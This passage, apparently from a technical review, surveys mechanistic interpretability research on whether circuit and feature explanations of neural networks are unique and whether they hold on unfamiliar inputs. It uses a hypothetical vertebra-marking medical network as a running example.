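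Much of this instability comes from circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random sets of connections. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got about 51% of examples right. If two circuits can't do the task, their disagreement isn't evidence that the task has two mechanisms. Mahale notes that the study covers one model and one task.

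Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three newer models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, for 28 of 32 questions across the three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

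Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

These alternatives need not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 points and each of four neurons can take away 2. Any two of them change the answer, so there are disjoint pairs that work. If the lead is 7 points, all four are needed and the explanation looks unique, though each neuron still takes away 2. Consistent with this, Yavuz found disjoint subsets for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

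### Tests that exclude alternatives

If several explanations pass the same test, the test may be too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

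Interventions on single neurons help. When X is 1, forcing A to 0 leaves the real output at 1, because B is still on. The circuit with only A predicts 0, so it fails, and the circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is forced to 0. Only the circuit with both neurons passes, so the correct description is that the network has two copies, either of which is enough. Similarly, each of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 circuits could be a fragment of one larger, redundant mechanism.

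The choice of intervention also affects the conclusion. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a smaller Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same values for every question. They affected the answer but carried no detectable information about the particular city, even though the first result would normally count as good evidence that they help to recall capitals.

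A drawback of stricter tests is that each added intervention gives a simple explanation another chance to fail. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify each part it leaves out. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so.

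### Different circuits for one computation

Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped predict common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

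Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so the variation came largely from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms in these models.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because any two of them agreed hardly more often than chance about which examples they got right. This was true even of the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale changed the method.

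Whether an explanation seems unique also depends on the level of description. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole attention heads and layers of neurons are consistent across inputs, but are also much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input. The circuits of heads and layers are stable partly because they leave out what distinguishes one task from another.

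The clock and the pizza can also be described at more than one level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one answer.

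This description is true of both methods, but someone who knew only this description could not predict that only the pizza method has trouble with numbers opposite each other on a circle.

### When the features are unique

A mathematical result from October 2026 gives conditions under which one part of an explanation, the list of features, is unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents each input x as

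f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each aᵢ is a direction and zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- **Sparsity.** Strengths are never negative, and at most K of the M features are active for any input.
- **Distinguishable directions.** No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A has the directions as its columns. This makes it possible to recover the active features from f(x).
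- **Richness.** For every set of K features, the inputs vary the strengths enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional patterns covers them all.

Therefore, any other list of directions that reproduces f exactly and meets the first two conditions cannot use fewer active features per input. If the other list is shorter, it must use at least 2K features for some input. If it has the same length and the same K, it is the same list in a different order.

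Suppose two neurons represent three features, only one of which is active at a time, and the features push the activations east, north-east and north. A list of all three directions can describe each activation with one number along one direction, while a shorter list of east and north needs two numbers for a north-east activation. If any number of features could be active at once, there would be no reason to prefer the list of three.

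Ordinary data can lack richness. For example, if ribs and kidneys always appeared together in scans, one direction for the pair would work as well as two separate ones.

The theorem doesn't show that real models satisfy its assumptions, and there was reason to doubt that they do, because sparse autoencoders often find different features when only the random seed changes. But Peng and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, an autoencoder too small for the full list should still find the most common features if it allows the right number of features to be active. Larger autoencoders should then keep these features and add rarer ones.

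They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on up to 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in each of the five larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity limit, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

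The theory also explains why larger autoencoders sometimes replace broad features, such as "starts with a", with narrower ones, such as "starts with ab". In the tests, some of the lost broad features returned at the largest sizes. Allowing more features to be active prevented the loss, so part of the apparent instability came from the autoencoder's settings.

These results make it more plausible that a model has a preferred set of features, at least for common ones. They are weaker evidence that two different models share the same features. At the largest size, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in one embedding model had a close match in the other. Even a unique list of features would not show which circuit uses them, since the clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circular representations but compute with them differently.

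### Spare capacity and permissive tests

Trained networks differ because the data and the training procedure don't determine a single solution. Overparameterisation makes more solutions available, but a network needs very little spare capacity to have more than one. The model of ribs and kidneys, for example, has only two weights. Other causes can matter as much as the number of parameters. The strength of attention helped to determine whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm, and Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks had the same layout but got their weights in different ways.

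After training, a network's weights and every step of its arithmetic are fixed, so spare capacity can produce rival explanations mainly by leaving redundant parts in the network. Méloux and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this effect. They kept the middle layers at three neurons each and trained networks to compute more logical operations at once, which left less spare capacity. The number of explanations per operation fell significantly, up to four operations. The number of explanations also rises with width, but this result is harder to interpret because a wider network offers more combinations to test.

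The methods cause much of the rest. Arbitrary cut-offs, equivalent wordings and circuits that barely do the task increase the number of explanations without adding mechanisms. In Mahale's study, holding circuit size constant reduced disagreement from 73% to 27% in the same model. Nobody has measured both causes in one network, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. The very large counts probably result more from permissive tests than from the networks, but some redundancy would remain even with better tests.

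If the vertebra network can place the mark from either the ribs alone or the kidneys alone, then "it uses the ribs" and "it uses the kidneys" both pass a test of sufficiency, but both are incomplete. Covering the ribs, then the kidneys, then both would reveal this redundancy. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the network, because new starting weights could change how much the network relies on each.

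## Whether a simple description holds beyond the inputs it was made from

An explanation of the vertebra network based on ordinary scans could be wrong for every patient with rudimentary or missing twelfth ribs and still match the network on about 92% of a random sample. An explanation is itself a model fitted to a sample of the network's behaviour, so it can match that sample and fail elsewhere. Several explanations may fit the same sample, and they are most likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

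### What a simplification leaves out

Let p again be the evidence from the ribs and q the evidence from the kidneys. Suppose a network has two activations, p + q and p − q, and outputs half their sum, which is p, so it relies only on the ribs. In ordinary scans p equals q, so the second activation is always zero, and a researcher can drop it without changing any output. The simplified network computes ½p + ½q. For a patient with p = 0 and q = 1, the original network outputs 0 and the simplified one outputs ½. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the original network gives the kidneys half the weight.

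Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar mismatches in trained transformers. Their first models learned to complete strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing the query, a list of 32 numbers at the current position, with the key, a similar list at each earlier position.

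The team simplified this head in three ways. The first kept only the directions along which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. The second used the same strings to find a few typical keys and queries, then replaced each key and query with the nearest typical one. The third used no data and made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, it disagreed with the original far more often, although the original was still almost always right. The third method's simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better. A simplification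 can therefore make a network look either less or more reliable than it is.

The main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail the head needed for new patterns. Many of the simplified head's errors were an even number of positions away from the correct bracket.

The mismatch also appeared in four-layer models that completed computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The worst affected head seemed to help copy names from earlier in a function. When this head, one of 16 in the model, was reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model reproduced 75% of the original's correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages that were not in the training data. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because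 code offers other clues to the right bracket.

Including unfamiliar inputs in the data used to make the simple description might help, but an important feature can still be dropped if it varies too little. Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which nobody could have discovered by showing the cells simple bars and grids.

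### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof that covers every possible input avoids depending on a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no layers of neurons, and on average they get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences right.

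Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 3, 17, 20, 19, the head therefore gives about 76% of its attention to 20, 22% to 19 and 2% to 17, so 20 gets the highest score.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every sequence. Gross and colleagues give a shorter proof that uses the model's structure. They show that the model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each using at most three of the original's distinct numbers. Many sequences share these simpler ones, so far fewer cases need checking. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the explanation and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

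| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate a minor part of the model | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation's error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

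The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the size of the proof's guarantee changes. In the last row, the guarantee disappears because of a part that contributes almost nothing to the models' answers. This happens because we can't treat an effect as small in a proof until we have proved a limit on it.

Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, and 16 unexplained parts each move that lead up or down by one point. If the movements are independent, their total is typically about 4 points, so the right answer keeps its lead. In the worst case, all 16 parts lower the lead, so without knowing how the parts combine, a proof has to count the answer as wrong. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle, and suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

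Taking the worst case of each part separately also adds to the loss. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their total is always zero, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by using their knowledge of which input each part mainly depends on. Without that correction, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

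*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. However, a guarantee may also be weak because nobody has found a good proof, and every guarantee applies only to a stated range of inputs. That range is easy to state when the inputs are four numbers below 64, but nobody can specify all the CT scans that a hospital might produce.

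### Features and probes on shifted data

For large models, researchers have to rely on tests with new kinds of data. A sparse autoencoder's features usually get their labels from the inputs that activate them most, so a label can be too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature of the language model Gemma-2-9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". They used AUC to measure how well the feature picked out prompts containing the phrase "living room". AUC is the probability that a random prompt with the phrase scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

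The team also compared two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect some property. They used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being translated or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes built from sparse autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Removing features that looked irrelevant helped only a little on two of the datasets, which suggests that the relevant features often failed to generalise.

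Ordinary probes can also be erratic on new kinds of input. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for signs that Gemma 2 recognises whether it can answer a question. On passages like those used for training, the best single autoencoder features were about 80% accurate and probes about 90%. The accuracy of both varied widely on yes-or-no questions, equations with missing values and questions about celebrities. The autoencoder contained good features for some of these other datasets, but searching the original passages did not find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar passages but did not beat the best single feature on new ones.

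Other results are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features from ordinary ImageNet photographs and reports that the features remained useful on sketches and artistic renditions. Some failures may also come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the network. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers a toy case with three concepts, in which the training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even when training gave them the correct feature values. A slower method, which searches separately for the few features that best rebuild each input, recovered all three concepts.

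### Predicting what a network will do

Interventions do not remove the problem if researchers use only familiar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The first accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule.

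Every model got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but the models differed from one another in how they treated strings like "())(". Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow by looking at its attention on familiar strings. Models with an attention head that distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule.

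They then disabled this pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on new strings was often large. Across the models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary on ordinary inputs may therefore be crucial on unusual ones, possibly because other components can replace it only in ordinary cases. For one common type of head, disabling the pattern made models follow the nesting rule more closely, so the pattern did not carry out the rule even though it was a good sign of it.

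Some one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings and only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have classified familiar strings this way, because they would have got half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. An explanation based on those inputs could easily have missed that circuit.

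Checking the mechanism again on each new input is safer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) do this with Llama-3-8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. The team locates the activations that store the information needed for the answer. For each new question, they copy those activations into the model's processing of several questions it already answers correctly, and check whether its answers change as the algorithm implies. If the answers do change this way, the team predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

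When Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Their check distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests on shifted inputs. Its advantage was small (0.81 against 0.77) on general-knowledge questions with a distracting passage added, where the team knew only part of the mechanism. The check is in effect a version of Elton's warning light that responds when a known mechanism stops working, which is more relevant than whether an input lies in the convex hull of the training data.

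Li and colleagues' signal was predictive without being a cause, whereas Huang and colleagues found that causal features predicted best. The difference may come from their methods, since Li and colleagues could learn what a pattern meant by comparing hundreds of similar models. Someone with a single deployed model usually has no similar models to compare it with.

### Whether a finding carries over to another model

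Another model is also outside the sample from which an explanation was made. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes to state exactly which part of a finding should carry over. For an attention head, there are five possibilities:

| Correspondence | What the other model should have |
|---|---|
| Functional | A head that does the same job |
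| Developmental | A head that appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | A head in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | A head that interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | A head with a similar location or shape in the space of weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all the models. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The layer in which the head appeared varied much more. Larger models developed this pattern earlier and more strongly.

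This is a favourable case because the component is very simple and the models all belong to one family and learned from the same data. Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test what the rest of the model did with the result. Even models that compute the same function can use different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition show.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) ask researchers who make claims about features to name the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset, because each can change the result (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). The dataset mattered in early work that represented words as lists of numbers and solved analogies by arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. One set of word representations solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a broader one. The definition of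 the feature mattered in a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes could identify pieces as black or white only 62–75% of the time, but could identify them as "my" or "your" pieces 99% of the time.

### Explanations for a limited purpose

An explanation doesn't have to cover every input to be useful. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which develops tools for particular tasks. In one pragmatic project, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. A probe does not explain how a model processes a request, but someone who only wants to flag harmful requests may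 not need that explanation.

A description that holds for only one dataset can also expose a fault in that dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that helped distinguish AI-written text from human text, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The feature would be a poor detector elsewhere, but it led them to discover that the AI-written examples in this dataset more often ended with a full stop. A classifier could therefore do well on the dataset without learning much about writing. Logistic regression on the raw activations led to the same discovery, so the autoencoder was not essential.

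A hospital could similarly train a probe to detect missing twelfth ribs and send those scans to a radiologist. The probe would protect patients from a known weakness even if nobody could explain how the network finds L1 in everyone else. It would not protect them from weaknesses nobody had thought of, and the hospital would still have to test the probe on scans from other machines and other groups of patients.

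### What evidence to ask for

A figure such as "the explanation matches the network on 95% of scans" means little without a breakdown by type of patient. A random test set of 40 scans would include about three people with missing or rudimentary twelfth ribs. Even if the explanation failed for 63% of such people, it would be right for all three about one time in 20. If it were right for 100 out of 100 such people, we could rule out failure rates above about 3% by the same standard.

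The test should also include scans for which rival explanations predict different marks, since even thousands of ordinary spines can't show whether the network relies on the ribs or the kidneys. Researchers should write down where they expect the network to place its mark before they run it. Some of these predictions should be of mistakes, because correct marks are easy to predict when the network is right 98% of the time. If the explanation rests on ablations, researchers should repeat them on the unusual scans.

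Users should also ask what the explanation leaves out, what the researchers replaced those parts with during testing, and whether a simpler method predicts the network's behaviour as well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that understanding a model's internals may let researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but says that current methods still have significant difficulty detecting failures to generalise.

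The amount of evidence needed depends on the use. For a warning light, the hospital mainly needs to know how many of the network's errors the light catches and how often it gives a false alarm. To let the network mark vertebrae without a radiologist's check, the hospital would also need to know how accurate the marks are when the light stays off.
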